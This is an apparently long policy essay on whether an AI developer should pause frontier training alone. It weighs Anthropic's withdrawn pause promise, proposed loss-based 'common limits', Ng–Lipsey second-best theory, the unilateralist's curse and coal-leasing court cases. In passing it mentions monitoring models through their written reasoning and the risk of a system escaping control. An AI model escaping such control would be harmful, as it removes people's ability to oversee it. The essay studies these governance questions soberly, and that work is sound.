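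Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, objected that the point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when circumstances are unfavorable. He also said that Anthropic had used its commitments to recruit staff, dismiss critics and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to regulate. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed parts of this but accepted that many statements by the company and its staff in 2023 and 2024 had made the policy sound far more binding than it was, and that this showed poor judgment. Thomas prefers version 3.0 because he thinks the strict thresholds led the company to work on the wrong things.

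Williams and Freund were also critical at first but became more positive. They see three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, which in its own view would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception, which would have rewarded it for understating how much risk it was adding. Or it could openly drop the promise and publish more about its risks, which they think was the best option. The lost promise matters less to them than to other critics, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Still, they say a pause would have credibly signaled that the risks were serious, and they don't expect a report admitting to unacceptable risk to have the same effect.

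A conditional promise can influence rivals only if they believe it. If a company has withdrawn one promise when it became burdensome, its rivals have less reason to think it will keep the next. Suppose a rival would hold back as long as it was at least 60% sure that Anthropic would do the same. A policy change that lowered the rival's confidence from 70% to 50% would end its cooperation, even if Anthropic intended to keep its new promise. But rivals who had never believed the old promise might find the new one more credible, because it is easier for Anthropic to keep.

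The change may also influence other companies' policies. Eleven companies had adopted similar frameworks by the time Williams and Freund wrote, and the two feared that some would treat Anthropic's decision as permission to weaken theirs without publishing more in return. They also argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei's second essay partly does this by proposing a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and rules for pacing frontier development.

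The dispute was still going on when Amodei's essay appeared. Twelve days earlier, on November 18, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had organized a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the withdrawn promise to pause. Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, though a company in second place can still set an example. He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field, but he thinks Anthropic's record justifies its strategy overall. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic draws others into both races, and that this is a bad trade-off if even the best company's safety practices are far from adequate.

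Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit that he was wrong if Anthropic pauses for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. The six-week delay in pretraining hardly meets that standard if, as Lifland estimates, it sets back dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

### Limits that depend on the model

A promise to pause can depend on what a model can do instead of on what rivals do. Such a promise has some advantages over stopping at once. Researchers can study stronger models before the pause begins, companies don't have to give up anything they are already doing, and more people can agree not to build something that tests have shown to be dangerous. But the tests have to be clear. Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that a company can spend years unable to show either that a model is dangerous or that it is safe.

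In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a condition that would be easier to measure. He suggested "common limits" based on pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text, and on other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross these limits until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone might be a replacement for the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

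*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out a problem with comparing companies this way. Models divide text into pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but the first divides it into 130 tokens and the second into 170. Their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59, so a lower limit of 0.7 would stop only the second. Measuring loss per character on the same text would solve this particular problem.

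Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which companies rarely do. He considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks a complete system of limits would have to make up for several of its drawbacks. For example, loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit while using that stage of training to make its models much more capable.

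Common limits would avoid some of the weaknesses of Appendix A. Companies could agree on a limit before any of them reached it, so nobody would have to give up a lead to sign. They would only have to judge whether a competitor had passed a published number, not assess all of its safety work. But getting every developer to agree could be difficult. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had taken his staff through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. The article predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard agreement was.

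The companies would also have to decide what happens if one of them crosses the limit. If the others may then cross it too, the limit lasts only until the least careful company breaks it. If the others must still observe it, each company will have made much the same promise that Anthropic withdrew in February.

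## Who must prove what when the effects are unclear

Companies could take years to agree on common limits, and until they do, each has to decide for itself whether to hold back. To predict the effect of a lone pause, a developer would have to know how much work would move to its rivals and how much more dangerous their systems are than its own. At present it can only guess at both. If those guesses don't settle whether to pause, it needs a default rule for acting without better evidence. That rule could be to follow the ideal or to carry on as before.

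### Ng's third best and Lipsey's reply

In *Towards a Theory of Third‐Best*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng returns to an idea he first published in 1977. He argues that policymakers facing what he calls informational poverty should follow the first-best rule, the one that would be right if everything else were in order. These policymakers know that distortions elsewhere in the economy have probably moved the best policy away from the ideal one, but they have no idea in which direction. For an AI developer the first-best rule is ideal restraint, so Ng's argument seems to favor a lone pause.

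Suppose that under full compliance each developer should pause for six months. Rivals' noncompliance has changed the best length for the careful developer to either four months or eight, with equal probability. If the value of the outcome is 100 minus the square of the error in months, a six-month pause is worth 96, because it is off by two months either way. An eight-month pause is worth 100 if eight months is best and 84 if four months is best, an average of 92.

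Guessing is a bad bet here because errors do disproportionately more harm as they grow. The first two months of error reduce value by 4, and the next two reduce it by another 12. On a graph, value would form a hill that gets steeper farther from the top. Economists call this shape concave, and Ng considers it a reasonable assumption.

In *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, Lipsey replies that no such curve can stay concave forever if it measures the welfare of a whole society. If it did, a high enough tax on peanuts could reduce everyone's welfare to zero. But people would eventually stop buying peanuts, and raising the tax further would do no more harm, so the curve must flatten out.

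Suppose that no error can reduce a pause's value by more than 20, perhaps because pausing for longer makes no difference once a rival has taken a permanent lead. Suppose also that rivals' conduct has moved the best length by five months, to either one month or eleven. A six-month pause is then certain to be worth 80. A pause of one month or eleven is worth 100 if the guess is right and 80 if it is wrong, so either guess averages 90, which is better than the six-month ideal. Lipsey accepts that Ng's rule holds when one small distortion has moved the best policy slightly, but several companies racing to build advanced AI are not a small distortion.

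Lipsey's other objection is to the starting point of Ng's proof, an economy that meets every ideal condition until something goes wrong in another market. No real policymaker has ever been in that position. If officials don't know whether to raise or lower a tax from its present level, the same reasoning about concave curves implies that they should leave it alone, whether or not that level is ideal. In *Concluding Comments to the Debate*, Lipsey and Ng agree that both of their theories are formally correct. Ng still thinks his rule applies to people who aren't already following the first-best rule, and Lipsey disagrees.

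The table applies the first curve, without the limit on losses, to a developer that isn't pausing. A negative number means speeding up.

| Best length of pause (equal chances) | Value of carrying on | Value of a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 8 months | 60 | 96 |
| −2 or 2 months | 96 | 60 |

In the first row, the possibilities lie on either side of the ideal, as Ng assumes, while in the second they lie on either side of what the developer is doing now. Someone who knew nothing couldn't choose between the rows, so neither default follows from ignorance alone.

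It is also unclear what staying put would mean for an AI developer. A tax that officials leave alone stays at the same level, but a company that carries on as before keeps training stronger models, so the danger changes. Staying put could therefore mean continuing that policy, or it could mean pausing, which would change the policy but keep the company's most dangerous model the same. Lipsey's practical reason for staying put is that officials should spend their limited time on markets they know something about. That is sensible for a market like peanuts, but much less persuasive when the neglected market could cause a catastrophe.

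In practice we know something about the effects of a pause. *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* discusses Ng's example of a factory whose smoke pollutes its surroundings. Ng would tax the smoke without first working out how the tax affects every other market. Lipsey would too, but he denies that this is a case of informational poverty, because we know we want less smoke. The danger of an accident in the developer's own laboratory is like the smoke. If that danger were all we knew about, we should pause. But we also know of several ways a pause could help or hinder rivals.

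Ng has extended his theory to charity, where similar problems arise. In an abstract Pablo shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ng argues that donors can raise expected welfare by concentrating on areas with serious problems, and should allow for indirect effects if they have the information. That advice is hard to follow when the information conflicts.

### When unknown effects cancel out

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we are almost entirely ignorant of the consequences of what we do. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, illustrates this with the example of helping an old lady across the road. Crossing slightly delays other people and so affects which children they conceive, and everything those children do is then partly a result of the good deed. Greaves thinks these effects neither fade with time nor cancel out, since the sum of many independent random effects tends to grow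 as their number increases. So we can hardly ever be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another.

She doesn't think this should stop us from helping. For any story in which crossing the road leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is a matching story in which staying on the pavement does. We have no reason to think either more likely, so these stories don't change the expected value of helping.

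Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, the idea that we should give possibilities equal probabilities when no evidence favors any of them. The principle can lead to contradictions. If we know only that a book's cover is a single color, the chance that it is red could be one half (it is red or it isn't) or much lower (red is one of many colors). Greaves accepts that the principle fails as a general rule, but she thinks it clearly works for pairs of stories that match exactly, as it does for a coin we know nothing about.

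She calls these cases simple, and contrasts them with complex ones, in which we have specific reasons to expect large effects in each direction and don't know how to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out nets to protect people from malaria. The nets save children's lives, which may also change the size of the population. Some people argue that a larger population would do serious harm, and others that it would be a benefit. These arguments aren't mirror images of each other, so we can't assume that they balance. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) replies that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than Greaves believes.)

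A lone pause will change which engineers meet and which children they have, and a developer can ignore that. It can't ignore the effects on rivals in the same way. Researchers may leave for a less careful company, but rivals may also progress more slowly because they have less to copy. These effects come from different mechanisms and may not be the same size. So neither supporters of pausing nor supporters of continuing can assume that they balance, and supporters of pausing can't count only the accidents that the pause would prevent.

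Greaves explores the idea that, in complex cases, people should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. In the earlier example of a careful developer with more dangerous rivals, the total risk was 22% if the developer continued and 18% + 12% × L if it stopped, where L is the leakage rate. If reasonable estimates of L run from 20% to 60%, the risk after stopping is between 20.4% and 25.2%.

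Whether the developer may pause or continue then depends on how we extend the rule of maximizing expected value. On a liberal version, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better on every reasonable estimate, so both pausing and continuing are permissible. On a restrictive version, an act is permissible only if no alternative is better on any reasonable estimate, which would forbid both. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* also starts from a liberal rule, and it questions many of effective altruists' rankings of causes.

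The liberal version seems more plausible, since the developer must either pause or continue. It supports the mildest conclusion of the second-best argument, that a company need not pause alone. But it equally permits a company to pause, so nobody could use these estimates to call that company irresponsible. It also leaves room for reasons unrelated to the total risk.

A developer that can't tell whether one kind of pause would help may still be able to tell that another would. Suppose it keeps its chips, pays its researchers to work on safety and promises to resume on a fixed date. If estimates of leakage for this pause run from 10% to 30%, the risk after stopping is between 19.2% and 21.6%. Every estimate puts the risk below the 22% from continuing, so the pause is better, though we don't know by how much. A developer that is unsure about a year-long halt should therefore look for a kind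 of pause that lowers the risk on every estimate.

A developer could also collect more evidence, though this won't always help. Lawson (2022) argues in *The Epistemology of Second Best* that a larger but still incomplete body of evidence can lead to worse decisions than a smaller one. For example, a developer might count every engineer who would leave during a pause but never estimate what its rivals would lose by having less to copy. It would become more confident that a pause does harm, but its forecast could become less accurate.

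### Who would be imposing the risk

A company that wants to store explosives next to a school has to show that this is safe, and parents who object don't have to prove there will be an explosion. Many people think AI developers are in the same position. Training a dangerous model exposes people to a risk they haven't agreed to, while stopping exposes nobody to any risk. On this view, if the evidence is unclear, the developer should stop.

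However, stopping can also expose people to harm. A company that operates a flood barrier can't walk away from it just because running it is risky. The careful developer may see itself as such a barrier, holding back a more dangerous rival. It may also point to people who will die of diseases that advanced AI could have helped to cure.

A frontier developer differs from the flood-barrier company in important ways. The town asked for the barrier, relies on it and can send engineers to inspect it. Floods also happen whether or not the company exists, whereas the developer may have helped create the race it offers protection from. To rely on this comparison, a developer would have to show that people have given it the job, or at least would if they understood what it was doing. The comparison with lost cures is stronger in one respect, because those patients are already in danger. But they could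 receive the same cures somewhat later, and an existential disaster can't be undone.

The asymmetry between imposing risk and failing to prevent it need not be absolute. In the same example, the developer itself contributes 4 percentage points of risk, and stopping adds 12 × L points from its rivals, where L is the leakage rate. If we count each point the developer imposes as equivalent to two points it fails to prevent, its own 4 points count as 8, and stopping is the better choice when leakage is below two thirds, compared with one third under equal weighting. If we count imposed risk three times as heavily, stopping is never the worse choice, even at 100% leakage.

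People will disagree about the right weight. A very high one would require a developer to stop even if many more people would certainly die as a result, like the old woman in the fable from *The Brothers Karamazov* who kicked the other sinners away from her onion. A weight of one would make it irrelevant whether a company built the dangerous system itself. Most people's views probably lie somewhere in between, in which case the asymmetry decides close cases but not every case.

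### The unilateralist's curse

A lone pause may seem to be an example of the unilateralist's curse, since it is unilateral. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which any member can do something that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for everyone, but they have to estimate whether the act would do good, and some will be too optimistic. If the act would do harm, one mistaken member is enough to bring it about. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-19th century. Thomas Austin did so in 1859, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

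Let V be the true value of the act. Each member's estimate is V plus a random error, and F(x) is the probability that an error is below x. When V is negative, the chance that at least one of N members wrongly expects a benefit is

1 − F(−V)^N.

If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, this chance is about 16% for one member, 50% for four and 58% for five.

Building a dangerous AI system fits this description well. Any frontier developer could do it, everyone would bear the risk, and the most optimistic developer decides for all of them. Bostrom and his coauthors also describe the reverse case, in which any member can spoil something that needs everyone's cooperation, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. One refusal would likewise be enough to end a general pause. Both versions of the curse count against the developer that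 carries on.

A lone pause is different, since other developers can still build what they like. But if the pause would give a reckless rival the lead, it affects everyone, and the developer most likely to try it is the one most optimistic about it. Brandt gave the same warning about countries that cut their emissions alone. So a developer considering a lone pause should be a little suspicious of its own optimism. Bostrom and colleagues think the unilateralist's curse is milder for acts that people can undo, so a developer should be more suspicious when its decision is irreversible. A company can undo a pause by resuming training after a few months, but it can't take back a system that has escaped its control.

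The model assumes that an act has the same value no matter who performs it. A careful developer would deny this, because it expects its own system to be safer than anyone else's. That puts its case outside the model, but a similar mistake is possible. If four companies each estimate how much safer they are than the others, the one that overestimates its advantage the most will feel the strongest duty to be first.

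To avoid the curse, the members could share what they know or adjust for their own likely optimism. In one version of the model, where values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, each member of a group of two should act only if their estimate is above 0.54. In a group of four, the threshold rises to 1. The members could also agree to decide together. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss the dangers. They held a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines.

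A vote is another possibility, but the result depends on who votes. As Bostrom and his coauthors note, counting only those who are able to act leaves out people who thought the act was a bad idea and therefore never acquired the ability. A vote among frontier developers would exclude the public, as well as everyone who declined to start such a company because they thought it too dangerous. The developers might reasonably refuse a vote to any company that wouldn't accept the result, but if that company then carried on, the others would again have to decide whether to hold back while a competitor did not.

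### When the judge has a stake in the answer

Everyone in that model is unselfish and unbiased, but frontier developers stand to make a lot of money if they continue. Suppose this leads each company to overestimate the value of continuing by a further 0.5. If the true value is −1, the chance that a single company makes the wrong choice rises from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one of four does so rises from 50% to 77%. Combining the four companies' estimates wouldn't help much, because that reduces errors that differ between companies but not a bias they share.

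A biased claim can still be true, so the public should discount it without assuming the opposite. Suppose a developer would say that continuing is safer 90% of the time when this is true and 60% of the time when it is false. Someone who was 50% confident that continuing is safer should be only 60% confident after hearing the developer say so. If an outside evaluator would say the same thing 90% of the time when it is true and 20% when it is false, hearing it from the evaluator instead should raise that person's confidence from 50% to 82%.

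For the same reason, a company's admissions against its own interests are valuable evidence. Suppose a developer has a 40% chance of admitting that a pause is safer if it is, and a 10% chance if it isn't. After such an admission, an observer who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should put the chance that a pause is safer at 80%. Unwelcome findings in Anthropic's risk reports are therefore more informative than its conclusion that the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier.

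Critics can have a stake too. A rival may want its competitor to pause, and a campaign group may raise more money when people are frightened. Their forecasts need the same checking, although neither usually proposes to train a dangerous model.

### How two courts treated replacement coal

Courts have had to decide how much evidence to require for a claim like "others will build it anyway". In 2010 the US Bureau of Land Management published a study of proposed coal leases in Wyoming. Four of them, holding about two billion tons of coal, would extend the lives of two mines that together produced almost 20% of the country's coal. The bureau concluded that refusing the leases wouldn't reduce national emissions, because other mines would supply the same amount of coal instead.

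In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this conclusion as arbitrary. The bureau had offered no evidence that other mines could replace 230 million tons a year at a similar price. It had relied on a government energy forecast but ignored the part in which coal was 52% more expensive in 2030 and Americans used 16% less of it. The court added that the assumption would have been irrational even with more data, because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. The bureau had also said that the replacement coal would cost more.

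The environmental groups that challenged the leases had the burden of proof in this case, and the law presumes that an agency's decision is valid. The groups had given the bureau no facts to support their objection when it asked for comments. They won anyway, because the bureau had based its decision on a factual claim it didn't support. A party with the presumption in its favor can therefore still have to provide evidence for the claims it relies on.

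The victory was limited because the court didn't require the Bureau of Land Management to use a particular economic model, and it left the leases in place. Mining had already begun on three of them. The bureau's *Wright Area Coal Leasing 10th Circuit Court Remand Environmental Assessment* (2018) responded to an order to redo the analysis. Under the relevant law, an agency may even choose the more harmful option, as long as it discloses its reasons and they are rational.

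An Australian court went further two years later. In *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019), a company appealed to the New South Wales Land and Environment Court against the refusal of an open-cut coal mine that would have produced 21 million tonnes over 16 years. It argued that if Australia didn't mine the coal, countries such as India and Indonesia would. The legal summary *Gloucester Resources case* quotes the chief judge, Brian Preston, who found no certainty that new mines would open elsewhere. That would depend on prices and other supplies of coal, and the company hadn't produced the evidence. He said other countries might also follow Australia's example and refuse new mines.

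Preston then made an argument that doesn't depend on the coal market. If a mine's environmental effect is unacceptable, he wrote, it "remains unacceptable regardless of where it is caused". The possibility that another mine would do the same harm was no reason to approve this one. This is close to the idea that whoever imposes a risk must justify it. But Preston was comparing a definite mine with a hypothetical one. If a dirtier mine had been certain to open in its place, refusing permission would have made the climate worse, and his argument would have been harder to accept.

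He dismissed the appeal mainly because of the mine's effects on the valley and the people living there, and its emissions were a further reason. The summary lists eight earlier cases in which Australian courts or the national government had accepted some version of the company's argument, which it calls the "Drug Dealers Defence". So the ruling doesn't reflect a settled rule, even in Australia.

Both courts refused to presume that others would do the same harm, and neither required proof that they wouldn't. That seems right for AI developers too, since a company that cites its rivals is making a factual claim that it is usually better placed than the public to support. But the coal cases were mostly about whether replacement would be complete, and a lone pause can do harm at much lower rates of replacement if the rivals are more dangerous. A developer could accept everything the courts said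 about markets and still have a good argument if it had evidence that its rivals were more dangerous.

### What each side would have to show

A developer that says pausing alone would make the world less safe should first specify the pause. Evidence against stopping all research for a year isn't evidence against waiting two weeks before using a new model. The developer then needs an estimate of leakage that includes rivals' losses as well as their gains, and a comparison of how dangerous its systems and theirs are. People who have seen inside more than one company should make that comparison, or at least check it.

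Suppose estimates of the developer's own risk of disaster range from 10% to 20%, and its rivals' risk is estimated at 30%. A pause does harm if leakage is above one third when the developer's risk is 10%, or above two thirds when it is 20%. If estimates of leakage run from 40% to 60%, the developer hasn't proved that a pause would do harm. To prove it, the developer would need better evidence that its own risk is close to 10%, or that leakage is higher than estimated.

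The developer should also show that it has tried to change the situation it complains about, for example by offering to stop if its rivals do and by supporting ways to verify that they have. And it should say in advance what findings about its rivals or its own models would persuade it to pause. If none would, its forecast isn't the real reason it continues.

A developer that claims only that a pause would achieve nothing has less to prove about its rivals, but it needs another justification for the risk it imposes.

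Critics who say that a lone pause would make the world safer are also making a forecast, and the developer's failure to prove the opposite doesn't establish it. On the figures above, they haven't proved their case either, since the pause would do harm if the developer's own risk were 10%. They would have to show that leakage is below one third, or that the developer is more dangerous than it admits. They should also say how long the pause should last and what would justify ending it, because a pause that helps for three months may do harm after a year.

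Other critics may think the developer should stop because it has no right to impose the risk, whatever its rivals do. They need much less evidence about leakage, but they should state this reason openly and say how much extra danger from rivals they would accept before changing their minds. They also have to show that the developer's own work is dangerous. Safety tests and incidents such as July's attack on Hugging Face can help with this, and they are easier to investigate than how a rival would respond to a hypothetical pause.
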